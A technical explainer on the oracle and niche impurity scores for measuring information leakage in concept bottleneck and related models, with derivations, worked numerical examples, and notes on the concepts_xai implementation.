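# Oracle and niche impurity scores: computing them, reading them, and when they miss leakage

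## Concept models, leakage and what the two scores are meant to measure

The oracle impurity score (OIS) and the niche impurity score (NIS) are meant to measure how well a concept-based model keeps information about different concepts separate. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) introduced both scores. A concept-based model is a neural network with an internal layer where each unit, or group of units, stands for one named, human-readable concept, such as "wing is black". Such a unit should carry information about its own concept, but in practice it often carries information about other concepts too, which nobody could guess from its name.

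### Concept bottleneck models

Most of this work starts from the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues put into its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their test cases was identifying birds in the CUB dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. They used 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. They cleaned the attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings.

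The model has two parts. An encoder $g$ takes a photograph $x$ and produces one value per attribute. A label predictor $f$ takes only those 112 values and predicts a species, so the whole prediction is $f(g(x))$. A user can look at the attribute values to see why the model predicted a certain species, and can also correct them. If the model has missed a black wing, the user replaces that value with the true one and runs the label predictor again. This is called an intervention, and it is one of the main reasons for building a CBM.

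Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the true attributes from photographs while the label predictor learns to predict species from the true attributes, and the two parts meet only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way but then fits the label predictor to the encoder's outputs. Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising

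$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big).$$

The first term is the error on the species $y$, the sum adds up the errors on the individual concepts $c_j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the concept errors get. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that is not trained to predict the concepts, and as $\lambda$ approaches infinity, joint training approaches sequential training. On the birds, joint training gave the lowest species error of the three, about 20% against 24%, which helps explain its popularity.

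CBMs also differ in what the encoder passes to the label predictor. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) distinguishes hard, soft and logit CBMs. It uses "hard" for CBMs whose parts are trained independently, and "soft" and "logit" for CBMs that are trained jointly. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a vector. For each input, it computes one vector for "concept present" and one for "concept absent", then mixes them in proportion to the predicted probability. The table shows the four options for a bird whose wing the encoder rates 97% likely to be black.

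| Bottleneck | What the label predictor receives for "wing is black" | How a user intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | Set the value to 0 or 1 |
| Soft | 0.97 | Set the value to 0 or 1 |
| Logit | 3.5, the log-odds of 0.97 | Set the value to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training |
| Embedding | 0.97 × "present" vector + 0.03 × "absent" vector | Set the mixing weight to 0 or 1 |

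The percentile rule for logits is a workaround. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues chose a large value that the label predictor had already received as input.

### How a probability can carry a hidden message

Suppose a soft CBM outputs 0.99 for "wing is black" when the bird also has a curved beak, and 0.97 when the wing is black but the beak is straight. A person would read both numbers as "black wing, almost certainly", but the label predictor can recover the beak shape from the difference. A single hidden unit that stays at zero up to 0.97 and rises steeply afterwards is enough. If the CBM outputs logits instead, the two values become 4.6 and 3.5, and a linear layer can use that gap directly, without the hidden unit.

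Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built an extreme version of this code by hand, with five concepts. In their pure version, a concept that is present gets a random number between 0.95 and 1. In the impure version, they cut that interval into 16 equal slices, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and drew the number from the matching slice. They did the same with the interval from 0 to 0.05 for absent concepts. Anyone who knows the slicing can work out all five concepts from any one of the five numbers.

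*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that the concept loss rewards a unit for encoding all of its concept but never penalises it for encoding more. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still minimise that loss. Joint training encourages units to encode more, since any extra information that improves the species prediction lowers the total loss.

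This excess information is called leakage, and it also occurs without that motive. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to recognise handwritten fours and fives on images that included neither digit. They then froze it and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using the two resulting probabilities. The true concept labels were useless here because they were always "no", yet the label predictor was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their explanation is that a classifier's probability depends on how far an input lies from the decision surface, so it preserves part of the layout of the data. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same pattern on artificial data with concepts that are uninformative by design. Soft concept values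 gave high task accuracy, and thresholding them to 0 or 1 reduced it to about 0.5.

Leakage makes weights harder to interpret because a large weight on "wing is black" may be partly a weight on the beak. It harms interventions more directly. When a user confirms that the wing is black for the bird with the straight beak and a wing value of 0.97, the value is set to 1. This is closer to the code for a curved beak, so the prediction may move towards curved-beaked species although the user made no claim about beaks. Parisini and colleagues give a medical example in which a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the tumour-grade value also encodes signs of spread, a clinician who corrects the grade alters that hidden information too.

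Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, and that a model confined to an incomplete set must lose accuracy. On this view, some leakage is benign, provided that training also keeps the task loss low when users have set every concept to its true value. The dispute is over what to do with leakage once someone has found it, so leakage still needs to be measured.

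### Two kinds of leakage

The excess information can be about the other concepts or the task label. Espinosa Zarlenga expresses both cases using mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it, and $Y$ the task label.

- Inter-concept leakage: $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$ for some other concept $j$. The wing value is more informative about the beak than the true wing colour is.
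- Concept-task leakage: $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$. The wing value is more informative about the species than the true wing colour is.

The comparison with the true concept matters in both lines because wing colour is itself evidence about species. A wing value that carries exactly as much of that evidence as the true colour contains no leakage.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave an early, clear example of concept-task leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They graded arthritis in knee x-rays with CBMs that had only one concept each. For each of the ten concepts tested, the jointly trained model predicted the grade with less error than the true value of that concept allowed, while independently trained models showed no comparable advantage. In bird models, leakage may happen in an ordinary way. If the value for "curved beak" tracks signs of the species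 elsewhere in the photograph, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence of species, as *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains.

The two kinds of leakage overlap. If beak shape helps to identify the species, beak information hidden in the wing value makes that value more informative about both the beak and the species. Definitions also vary between papers. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) counts as leakage only the information about the label that the soft values add once all the hard values are known, so a hidden copy of the beak would not count if the hard beak value already supplied it. OIS and NIS target inter-concept leakage and don't take the task label as an input, so they cannot test a one-concept model like those of Margeloiu and colleagues, which has no second concept.

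### AUC, and why concept accuracy is not enough

Both scores rely on the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect ranking.

A true concept label takes only two values, and for a predictor like that the AUC has a simple form, which Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives. Write $s$ for the true-positive rate and $t$ for the true-negative rate. The positive example ranks strictly higher when the predictor is right about both examples, which has probability $st$. The two tie when it is right about exactly one of them, which has probability $s(1-t) + (1-s)t$. Therefore

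$$\text{AUC} = st + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(1-t) + (1-s)t\big] = \frac{s+t}{2}.$$

For instance, suppose that 60% of curved-beaked birds and 30% of other birds have black wings. Used to predict a curved beak, the true label "wing is black" has a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a true-negative rate of 0.7, so its AUC is 0.65 even with no model involved.

Concept accuracy, the measure that most papers report, cannot detect the hidden message. It thresholds each representation at 0.5 before comparing it with its own label, so 0.97 and 0.99 count as the same prediction. The AUC of a representation for its own concept also misses the message in this example. If every black wing scores at least 0.97 and every other wing scores below 0.05, the ranking is perfect regardless of the beak.

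Results from trained models support this. Parisini and colleagues compared two soft CBMs on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, both with perfect concept and task accuracy. When they replaced every concept with its true value, one model matched a label predictor trained on the true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. Koh and colleagues had already concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together do not determine how well interventions will work. Evaluation also needs a test of each representation against the labels of the *other* concepts.

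### Why not borrow a metric from disentanglement research

A neighbouring field already had many such tests. Disentanglement research tries to learn representations in which each coordinate follows one independent factor behind the data, such as the shape, size or position of an object. One of its metrics, the mutual information gap, finds the two coordinates that are most informative about a factor and measures how far the first is ahead of the second. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues raise four objections to using metrics of this family on concept models:

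- They assume that one number represents each concept. Some concept models use vectors or whole feature maps.
- They miss subtle impurities inside continuous values, of the 0.97-against-0.99 sort.
- Some of them need access to the process that generates examples from concepts. Such a process exists for computer-drawn shapes but not for photographs of birds.
- They treat dependence between concepts as a fault, although real concepts often depend on one another.

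Some of these objections are more serious than others. Vectors and missing generators limit where a metric can run, and only some metrics need a generator. Whether the metrics miss subtle impurities is an empirical question, which the authors tested with the hand-made codes described above. The correlation objection is more fundamental because it concerns what the metrics are meant to measure. The attributes in CUB are strongly correlated, so an encoder that reproduced every true label exactly would score as entangled on a metric that assumes independence.

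### From an informal test to a definition of purity

The new scores started from a check that Mahinpei and colleagues made in passing. They drew three independent random coordinates, defined three concepts by whether each coordinate was positive, and trained CBMs to predict whether at least two of the coordinates were positive. They computed the AUC of every bottleneck unit for every concept. Since the concepts were independent, a pure unit should score close to 1 for its own concept and close to 0.5 for the other two. The units scored between 0.63 and 0.67 for the other concepts even when the model had a unit for every concept, and about 0.75 for a concept left out of the bottleneck.

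The informal test uses an AUC of 0.5 as its baseline, which is right only when the concepts are independent. In the bird example, the true wing label predicts a curved beak with an AUC of 0.65. A wing unit that also reaches 0.65 has leaked nothing, but the test would mark it as impure. A unit at 0.5 has lost information about beak shape that wing colour should convey.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore replace the fixed baseline with a measured one. They compare how well the learned representations predict the true concepts with how well the true concepts predict one another. By their definition, a representation is pure if it predicts the other concepts about as well as its own true label does. Impurity is broader than leakage because it also includes predicting the other concepts worse than the true label does. Wing units at 0.80 and 0.50 both differ from the 0.65 baseline by 0.15,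 but only the unit at 0.80 holds excess information about the beak.

The OIS turns this comparison into a single number, taking one representation at a time. Information about the beak may also be spread across several units, none of which predicts it well alone. The NIS is meant for that case and measures how well groups of seemingly unrelated representations predict a concept together.

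## Computing the oracle impurity score

The OIS compares two $k \times k$ matrices of AUCs, where $k$ is the number of concepts. The purity matrix records how well each learned representation predicts each true concept, and the oracle matrix records how well the true concepts predict one another. The score is the distance between the two matrices, divided by the largest distance they could have.

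### The procedure

The computation needs a trained encoder and labelled examples that played no part in its training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the model's ordinary test set. The steps are:

1. Run the encoder on every test example and store its representation of each concept next to the true concept labels. The stored value should be whatever the label predictor receives, so a logit CBM needs its logits and not the probabilities.
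2. Split these examples at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. For every pair $(i, j)$, including the pairs with $i = j$, train a small network on the 80% to predict the true label of concept $j$ from representation $i$ alone. This network is called the predictor.
4. Compute the AUC of each predictor on the remaining 20% and write it in row $i$, column $j$ of the purity matrix $P$.
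5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the true label of concept $i$ in place of representation $i$. This fills the oracle matrix $O$.
6. Subtract one matrix from the other and compute

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert P - O \rVert_F, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \lVert A \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}^2}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert A \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all $k^2$ entries of $A$. Because it squares each entry, one gap of 0.2 counts as much as four gaps of 0.1, and a gap below the oracle counts as much as an equal gap above it.

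Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use predictors with one hidden layer of 32 units, trained for 25 epochs in batches of 128. The definition allows any non-linear model, though the model's size and training affect the result. Non-linearity matters because the information hidden in a unit's output may not steadily rise or fall with the output's value. Suppose a wing unit outputs 0.01 or 0.97 for birds with straight beaks and 0.03 or 0.99 for birds with curved ones. No single cut-off separates the two beak shapes, so a linear predictor would miss most of the information about them.

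The split in step 2 stops a predictor from getting a high AUC by memorising its examples. Both matrices should use the same split, so that an unusual test fold shifts both in the same direction and some of the error cancels.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat each entry as a proxy for the mutual information between a representation and a concept. They chose the AUC over a direct estimate of mutual information, such as one made by binning a unit's values in a histogram, because the AUC is practical to compute, has fixed bounds and works equally well when a representation is a vector.

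### What the oracle matrix contains

The diagonal entries of the oracle matrix are 1, since a true label predicts itself perfectly. The other entries are 0.5 for independent concepts and higher for related ones.

If all concepts are binary, counting labels gives the same entries as training the oracle predictors, unless the training goes wrong. A network whose input takes only two values can give only two different outputs, so its AUC is $(s+t)/2$, where $s$ is the true-positive rate and $t$ is the true-negative rate, as Muschelli derived. If the two concepts tend to exclude each other, the network learns to rank in the opposite direction and the AUC is $1 - (s+t)/2$.

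The oracle matrix may not be symmetric. In the earlier example, 60% of curved-beaked birds and 30% of other birds have black wings, and wing colour predicts beak shape with an AUC of 0.65. If 20% of all birds have curved beaks, then a third of black-winged birds have curved beaks, compared with one in eight of the others, and beak shape predicts wing colour with an AUC of only about 0.60. The wing unit and the beak unit therefore have different baselines for the same relationship, and transposing one matrix but not the other would produce false gaps. In both matrices, row $i$ corresponds to the source of the information and column $j$ to the concept being predicted.

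### The factor 2/k and the real ceiling

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take every AUC to lie between 0.5 and 1, because a predictor should do at least as well as guessing and cannot do better than perfect ranking. Two corresponding entries therefore differ by at most 0.5. The $k^2$ squared differences sum to at most $k^2/4$, whose square root is $k/2$. Multiplying by $2/k$ scales this maximum to 1.

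The assumption is only approximately true. With a finite test fold, a predictor with nothing to learn from will score slightly below 0.5 about half the time, and the formal definition of the purity matrix allows any value from 0 to 1. A learned entry of 0.46 against an oracle entry of 0.50 adds a gap of 0.04, as if the unit had lost information. Raising such entries to 0.5 before subtracting removes this error but departs from the published definition, so anyone who does it should report it.

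A score of 1 is out of reach for any encoder that has learned its concepts. Suppose that the concepts are independent and that every representation predicts its own concept perfectly. The $k$ diagonal gaps are then zero. That leaves $k(k-1)$ gaps of at most 0.5 each, so the score can be at most

$$\frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\frac{k(k-1)}{4}} = \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}}.$$

This ceiling is 0.71 for two concepts, 0.82 for three, 0.89 for five and 0.996 for the 112 concepts of the bird models. A score of 1 would require each representation to predict every concept perfectly except its own.

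Correlated concepts lower the ceiling further. If every true label predicts every other with an AUC of $a$, no off-diagonal entry can exceed its oracle baseline by more than $1 - a$, and the ceiling for an accurate encoder becomes $2(1-a)\sqrt{(k-1)/k}$.

The measured scores of the hand-made codes described earlier can differ widely from these ideal values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues generated the five concepts from normal variables with a correlation of 0.25, which gives an $a$ of about 0.58 and a ceiling of about 0.75. With perfect predictors, the impure code would have reached that ceiling, but it scored 0.226 because small predictors recover only part of such a fine code. The pure code scored 0.047 instead of 0. Chance errors in the AUCs are enough to explain this, because squaring prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. A gap of 0.026 in every off-diagonal entry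 would produce that score.

### A worked example with three concepts

Consider a model that describes images of simple objects with three concepts: "large" (1), "round" (2) and "red" (3). In the data, large objects are more often round, while colour is independent of both. The two matrices are

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.70 & 0.50 \\ 0.70 & 1 & 0.50 \\ 0.50 & 0.50 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.85 & 0.50 \\ 0.72 & 0.97 & 0.50 \\ 0.60 & 0.52 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix},$$

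and their difference is

$$P - O = \begin{pmatrix} -0.02 & +0.15 & 0 \\ +0.02 & -0.03 & 0 \\ +0.10 & +0.02 & -0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The nine squared entries add up to 0.0347, and two of them account for nearly all of that sum. Its square root is 0.186, and multiplying by 2/3 gives an OIS of about 0.124.

| Entry | What it measures | Gap | Squared gap | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | How well the "large" unit predicts roundness | +0.15 | 0.0225 | 65% |
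| (3,1) | How well the "red" unit predicts size | +0.10 | 0.0100 | 29% |
| (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) | How well each unit predicts its own concept | −0.02, −0.03, −0.01 | 0.0014 in total | 4% |
| (2,1), (3,2) | How well "round" predicts size and "red" predicts roundness | +0.02 each | 0.0008 in total | 2% |

The "red" unit leaks more information about size than the "round" unit, because it exceeds its oracle baseline by 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the "round" unit. The purity matrix alone would suggest the opposite, since the "round" unit predicts size better, at 0.72 against 0.60.

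The difference matrix is worth keeping because very different models can have the same OIS. If the entry for "large" and roundness were 0.55 instead of 0.85, its gap would be −0.15, which is a loss of information rather than leakage, but the score would still be 0.124. The score would also be 0.124 if all three units predicted their own concepts perfectly and all six off-diagonal entries exceeded the oracle by 0.076.

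The matrix also shows which interventions to distrust, here those on "large" and "red". From the OIS alone, a user would have no reason to check these two units before the "round" unit.

In a test fold of 200 examples, half of them positive, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. The two gaps of 0.02 are half that size, so they could be due to chance, but a gap of 0.15 is unlikely to be.

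### Several values, vectors and rare concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues worked with binary concepts and merged values where the data had more than two. For drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts in 40 rotations, their rotation concept records only whether the angle is among the first 20. For concepts that keep several values, they propose the mean one-against-all AUC. The predictor outputs a probability for each value, and an AUC is computed for each value against all the others. If the AUCs for squares, ellipses and hearts are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the matrix entry is 0.8. This mean gives rare and common values equal weight.

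The definition stores each label as a whole number. For a multi-valued concept such as rotation, a predictor that has to pick out rotation 17 must learn a narrow band around that number, which a small network may fail to do. The oracle diagonal would then fall below 1 even though the label determines the answer. Giving the predictor a separate 0-or-1 input for each value avoids this.

The formula is the same for vector representations. The predictor takes the entire vector for concept $i$, and the matrix still has one entry per pair of concepts. The predictors trained on learned representations become larger, but the oracle predictors for binary concepts don't, because they always take a single label. With 32 hidden units and one output, a predictor has 97 adjustable weights if its input is a single number and 577 if its input is a vector of 16 numbers.

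The AUC is undefined when a test fold contains only positive or only negative examples of a concept, which can happen when the concept is rare. If 10 of 1,000 test examples have a concept, a random 20% fold misses all ten with a probability of about 11%. The concept's entire column is then missing from both matrices, because every predictor of that concept is scored against the same labels. The procedure of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues has no rule for this case.

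A sensible remedy is to split the data separately for each concept, keeping the proportion of positives equal in both parts. This always puts two of the ten positives in the test fold. An AUC that depends on two positives is still very noisy, so it helps to repeat the split several times and average the results. If a concept never occurs in the test set, its row and column must be removed, and the score should use the smaller $k$. Filling the missing entries with 0.5 in both matrices is the worst option, because the difference is then zero and the untested column counts as free of leakage.

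### Cost

The number of predictors grows with the square of the number of concepts. The main benchmarks of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues have three, five and six concepts, so each matrix requires 9, 25 or 36 predictors. The bird data has 112 concepts, so each matrix requires 12,544 predictors, or 25,088 for both.

With 800 training examples and the published settings, training each predictor takes only 175 weight updates. For 112 concepts, this adds up to about 2.2 million updates per matrix, but the predictors are independent and can be trained in parallel.

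The oracle matrix depends only on the labels and the split, so it can be reused for every model tested on the same data. Comparing five training runs of a bird model requires five purity matrices and one oracle matrix, or 75,264 predictors, instead of the 125,440 needed if the oracle matrix is recomputed for each run. If the concepts are binary and the oracle entries are computed by counting, the total falls to 62,720. Training one network with 112 outputs for each representation would reduce the count to 112 per matrix. However, its outputs would share a hidden layer, unlike those of the published predictor, so its scores may not be comparable.

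### Matching units to concepts in unsupervised models

The purity matrix assumes that representation $i$ belongs to concept $i$. This holds for a CBM by construction, but some models learn their units without concept labels, so their training doesn't determine which unit stands for "round". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also wanted to score such models, including variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, so they first match units to concepts.

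Their method is greedy. It trains a predictor for every combination of unit and concept and finds the combination with the highest test AUC. It assigns that unit to that concept, sets both aside and repeats the search among the rest until every concept has a unit. The model must have at least as many units as there are concepts, and any leftover units play no part in the OIS. (The printed formula for updating the list of unmatched concepts subtracts from the list of units instead. This is evidently a misprint.)

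Greedy matching can go wrong when one unit is good at two concepts. Suppose that a model has two units and that the two concepts are independent:

| | AUC for "large" | AUC for "round" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Unit B | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The greedy method starts with the highest value and assigns unit A to "large". Unit B is left with "round", which it barely predicts, and the OIS is 0.75. The opposite assignment gives "large" to unit B at 0.90 and "round" to unit A at 0.94, and the OIS falls to 0.47 for the same model. A standard assignment algorithm, such as the Hungarian method, finds the pairing with the highest total AUC and needs no extra predictors. Reports of an unsupervised model's score should include the matching. A large difference between the greedy and the best pairing is a warning that the score depends as much on the matching as on the model.

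### The published code

Kazhdan (2022), one of the paper's authors, released the open-source library concepts_xai, which includes the file purity.py in its evaluation metrics folder. The current version, 0.1.0, needs Python 3.7 or 3.8, according to its instructions. It also pins old versions of its main dependencies, TensorFlow 2.3.2 and scikit-learn 0.24.0, so it is best installed in a separate environment.

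The data loaders and CBM class have defaults that differ from the paper's settings. Each difference takes effect before the metric runs and can change the resulting OIS.

| Setting | Paper | Library default |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular toy data, training and test samples | 2,000 and 1,000 | 85% and 15% |
| Concepts for the drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts | Five binary concepts | Five concepts with 3 to 16 values |
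| Task for the same drawings | 8 classes | 18 classes |
| Weight of the concept loss in a jointly trained CBM | 0.1 for tabular data, 10 for images | 0.01 |

With 3,000 tabular samples, the default split leaves 450 for testing, and only 90 of those are used to compute AUCs, compared with 200 in the paper's setup. For a concept that half the examples have, this raises the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 from about 0.04 to 0.06. The drawings need the one-against-all AUC unless the user first makes their concepts binary. The concept weight matters most for the encoder. A weight of 0.01 is a thousand times smaller than the one the paper used for images, so the resulting encoder may well leak a different amount than the paper's.

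Anyone who uses purity.py to reproduce published scores should also check that its split and predictors match the paper's: 80/20, one hidden layer of 32 units, 25 passes and batches of 128. Three quick tests will catch most mistakes in this or any other implementation:

- The matrices $P$ and $O$ from the three-concept example should give 0.124.
- True binary labels, used as the representations, should give 0, or very nearly 0 if the two matrices use different splits.
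- If the concepts are independent and every unit receives the full list of true labels as its vector, the score should be close to $\sqrt{(k-1)/k}$, or 0.89 for five concepts. A much lower value means that the predictors are failing to read information that is plainly there.

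## Computing the niche impurity score

The OIS tests one representation at a time, so it can miss information that a model spreads over many of them. Suppose that 100 of the 112 units in a bird model each give away a little about beak shape. Each predicts a curved beak with an AUC of 0.55, where its own true label would reach only 0.50. If the model has no other fault, its OIS is just 0.009. The label predictor, however, receives all the units at once. If the hints are normally distributed with equal spread, and independent of one another given the beak shape, then $n$ of them together reach an AUC of

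$$\text{AUC}_n = \Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 100 hints of 0.55 each, the result is 0.90.

Two units can even determine a concept together when neither predicts it alone. Suppose a model has three concepts, and the first is "beak is curved". Its second unit rises slightly whenever the background is bright. Its third unit rises slightly when the background is bright or the beak is curved, but not both. If half of all backgrounds are bright, regardless of the bird, neither unit alone predicts the beak better than chance. Together they determine it, because the beak is curved exactly when only one of them has risen. The OIS of this model can be zero.

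To compute the NIS, one predicts each concept from all the representations outside its niche, taken together. A concept's niche is the set of representations that are visibly related to it, so the NIS measures how much information about the concept the other representations contain. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues borrowed the word "niche" from ecology, where it means a part of the environment that supports certain kinds of life.

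### Nicher, niche and niche impurity

Like the OIS, the niche impurity score requires the encoder's representations $\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_k$ for a set of labelled examples and the true concepts $c_1, \dots, c_k$.

1. Measure how closely each representation $i$ follows each true concept $j$. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this measure the concept nicher and use the absolute Pearson correlation:
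$$\nu(i,j) = \big|\rho(\hat{c}_i, c_j)\big|.$$
2. Choose a threshold $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The niche of concept $j$ contains the representations whose correlation with it exceeds the threshold:
$$N_j(\beta) = \{\,i : \nu(i,j) > \beta\,\}.$$
3. Predict concept $j$ from the representations outside its niche, known as the niche complement. The AUC of this prediction is the niche impurity:
$$\text{NI}_j(\beta) = \text{AUC}\big(f(\{\hat{c}_i : i \notin N_j(\beta)\}),\; c_j\big).$$
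4. Average over the concepts and integrate over all thresholds:
$$\text{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{NI}_j(\beta)\; d\beta.$$

The classifier $f$ is a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each and one output per concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues approximate the integral by the trapezoid rule with 21 thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Writing $M(\beta)$ for the average niche impurity at one threshold, the score is

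$$\text{NIS} \approx 0.05\,\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}M(0) + M(0.05) + M(0.10) + \dots + M(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}M(1)\Big].$$

Integrating over the threshold avoids having to pick a single value. A low threshold removes every representation with even a slight linear relation to the concept, while a high one removes only those with the strongest linear relation.

The definition allows any nicher that returns values between 0 and 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose correlation because it is quick to compute, although it only measures linear association. If a representation is a vector, they use the largest absolute correlation among its coordinates to decide whether the whole vector belongs in the niche. This maximum is biased upward. In a sample of 200 examples, the largest of 16 chance correlations is typically about 0.14, so even an unrelated vector will often be in the niche at the lowest thresholds.

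The definition does not specify a data split, but the 80/20 split from the OIS works here too. The larger part is for computing the correlations and training the classifier, and the smaller part is for computing the AUCs.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three independent concepts, each present in half of the examples. Each representation predicts its own concept perfectly, but representation 2 also encodes concept 1. It outputs 0 or 0.11 when concept 2 is absent, and 0.89 or 1 when concept 2 is present. In each pair, the higher value indicates that concept 1 is present and the lower value that it is absent, and this indication is wrong in 10% of examples.

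The correlation between representation 2 and concept 1 is only 0.1, because the mark moves the output by 0.11 while concept 2 moves it by 0.89. A predictor that has learned the four values can still recover concept 1 with an AUC of 0.9. Each representation's correlation with its own concept is 1, or so close that no threshold on the grid falls between it and 1. All other correlations are zero.

| Threshold | Niche of concept 1 | Outside it | NI of concept 1 | NI of concepts 2 and 3 | Average |
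|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 0.500 |
| 0.10 to 0.95 | 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 each | 0.633 |
| 1 | Empty | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 each | 1.000 |

Below a threshold of 1, the niches of concepts 2 and 3 contain only their own representations, and nothing outside each niche helps to predict its concept. Concept 1's niche also includes representation 2 while the threshold is below 0.1, so the score does not measure the leak. At 0.1, representation 2 drops out because the inequality is strict, and the niche impurity rises to 0.9.

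For the exact integral, concept 1 contributes $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.86$ and the other two contribute 0.5 each. The NIS is their mean, 0.62. On the grid it is

$$0.05\,\big[\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 1) + 0.5 + 18 \times 0.633\big] = 0.63.$$

Most of the difference comes from the last threshold. No correlation can exceed 1, so at $\beta = 1$ every niche is empty and the classifier receives all the representations, including the concept's own. The niche impurity is then the AUC for predicting a concept from the entire bottleneck, which is 1 for an accurate model. This single point doesn't affect the exact integral, but it has a weight of 0.025 on the grid, so a model with perfect representations and no leakage scores 0.5125 instead of 0.5.

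The concept's own representation can also fall outside its niche at a lower threshold. Suppose a unit's output is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 when its concept is present, and between 0 and 0.5 when it is absent. The unit ranks the examples perfectly, but its correlation with the concept is only 0.87. At thresholds of 0.90 and above, it lies outside its own niche and still predicts the concept with an AUC of 1. If all the units of a model behave like this and the concepts are independent, the NIS is 0.56 without any leakage.

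The opposite happens at $\beta = 0$. Correlations measured on real data are almost never exactly zero, so every representation enters every niche and the classifier has no inputs left. The published definition leaves several details open, including how to score this case.

### What the classifier receives

The formula for niche impurity contradicts the sentence that explains it. In the formula, the classifier receives the representations outside the niche, but the sentence describes masking those representations, which would leave only the niche. The sentence must be a mistake. A niche usually contains the concept's own representation, so if the classifier received only the niche, accurate models would score close to 1 however pure they were. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also interpret an AUC of 0.5 as a sign that nothing outside the niche predicts the concept, which only makes sense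 if the classifier receives the representations outside the niche.

The code in Kazhdan's concepts_xai library is consistent with the formula. In niching.py, the function niche_impurity evaluates a single threshold. For each concept, it creates an array of zeros, copies the columns outside the niche into it and passes the result to the classifier. Another function in the file, niche_completeness, copies the columns inside the niche instead and measures how well they predict the concept.

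The code also uses the same classifier for every niche. The function niche_impurity receives a trained classifier and applies it to each concept without retraining, although each concept has a different niche. This agrees with the paper, where the NIS takes a single $f$ as its argument and the appendix describes training "a helper classifier". So one network probably learns to predict all the concepts from all the representations, and the procedure then sets some of its inputs to zero.

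This choice can hide leakage. In the worked example, a network that receives all three representations can read concept 1 from representation 1 without error, so it does not need to learn the hidden mark in representation 2. When representation 1 is set to zero, the network may predict concept 1 no better than chance, which lowers the NIS from 0.63 to 0.51. The same applies to the model with the bright backgrounds. Its NIS is about 0.67 if a new network can learn to combine the second and third units, but a network that never needed the combination will miss it. A low score from a single masked classifier therefore shows that this classifier did not rely on the complement, which is weaker evidence against leakage than a failed attempt to extract the information.

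The hand-made impure code of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues may show this effect. Each of its five units encodes all five concepts, so an ideal predictor would give a NIS of about 0.91, but the measured value was 0.72. Either the masked classifier had never learned to decode the units, or the code was too fine for a network of that size to decode.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, train CBMs with a penalty on the information that the concept layer keeps about the input, and use the NIS to check whether leakage falls. They restate the definition differently, with the classifier operating on a shorter vector that contains only the representations outside the niche. An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, so following this wording literally means training a new network for each niche.

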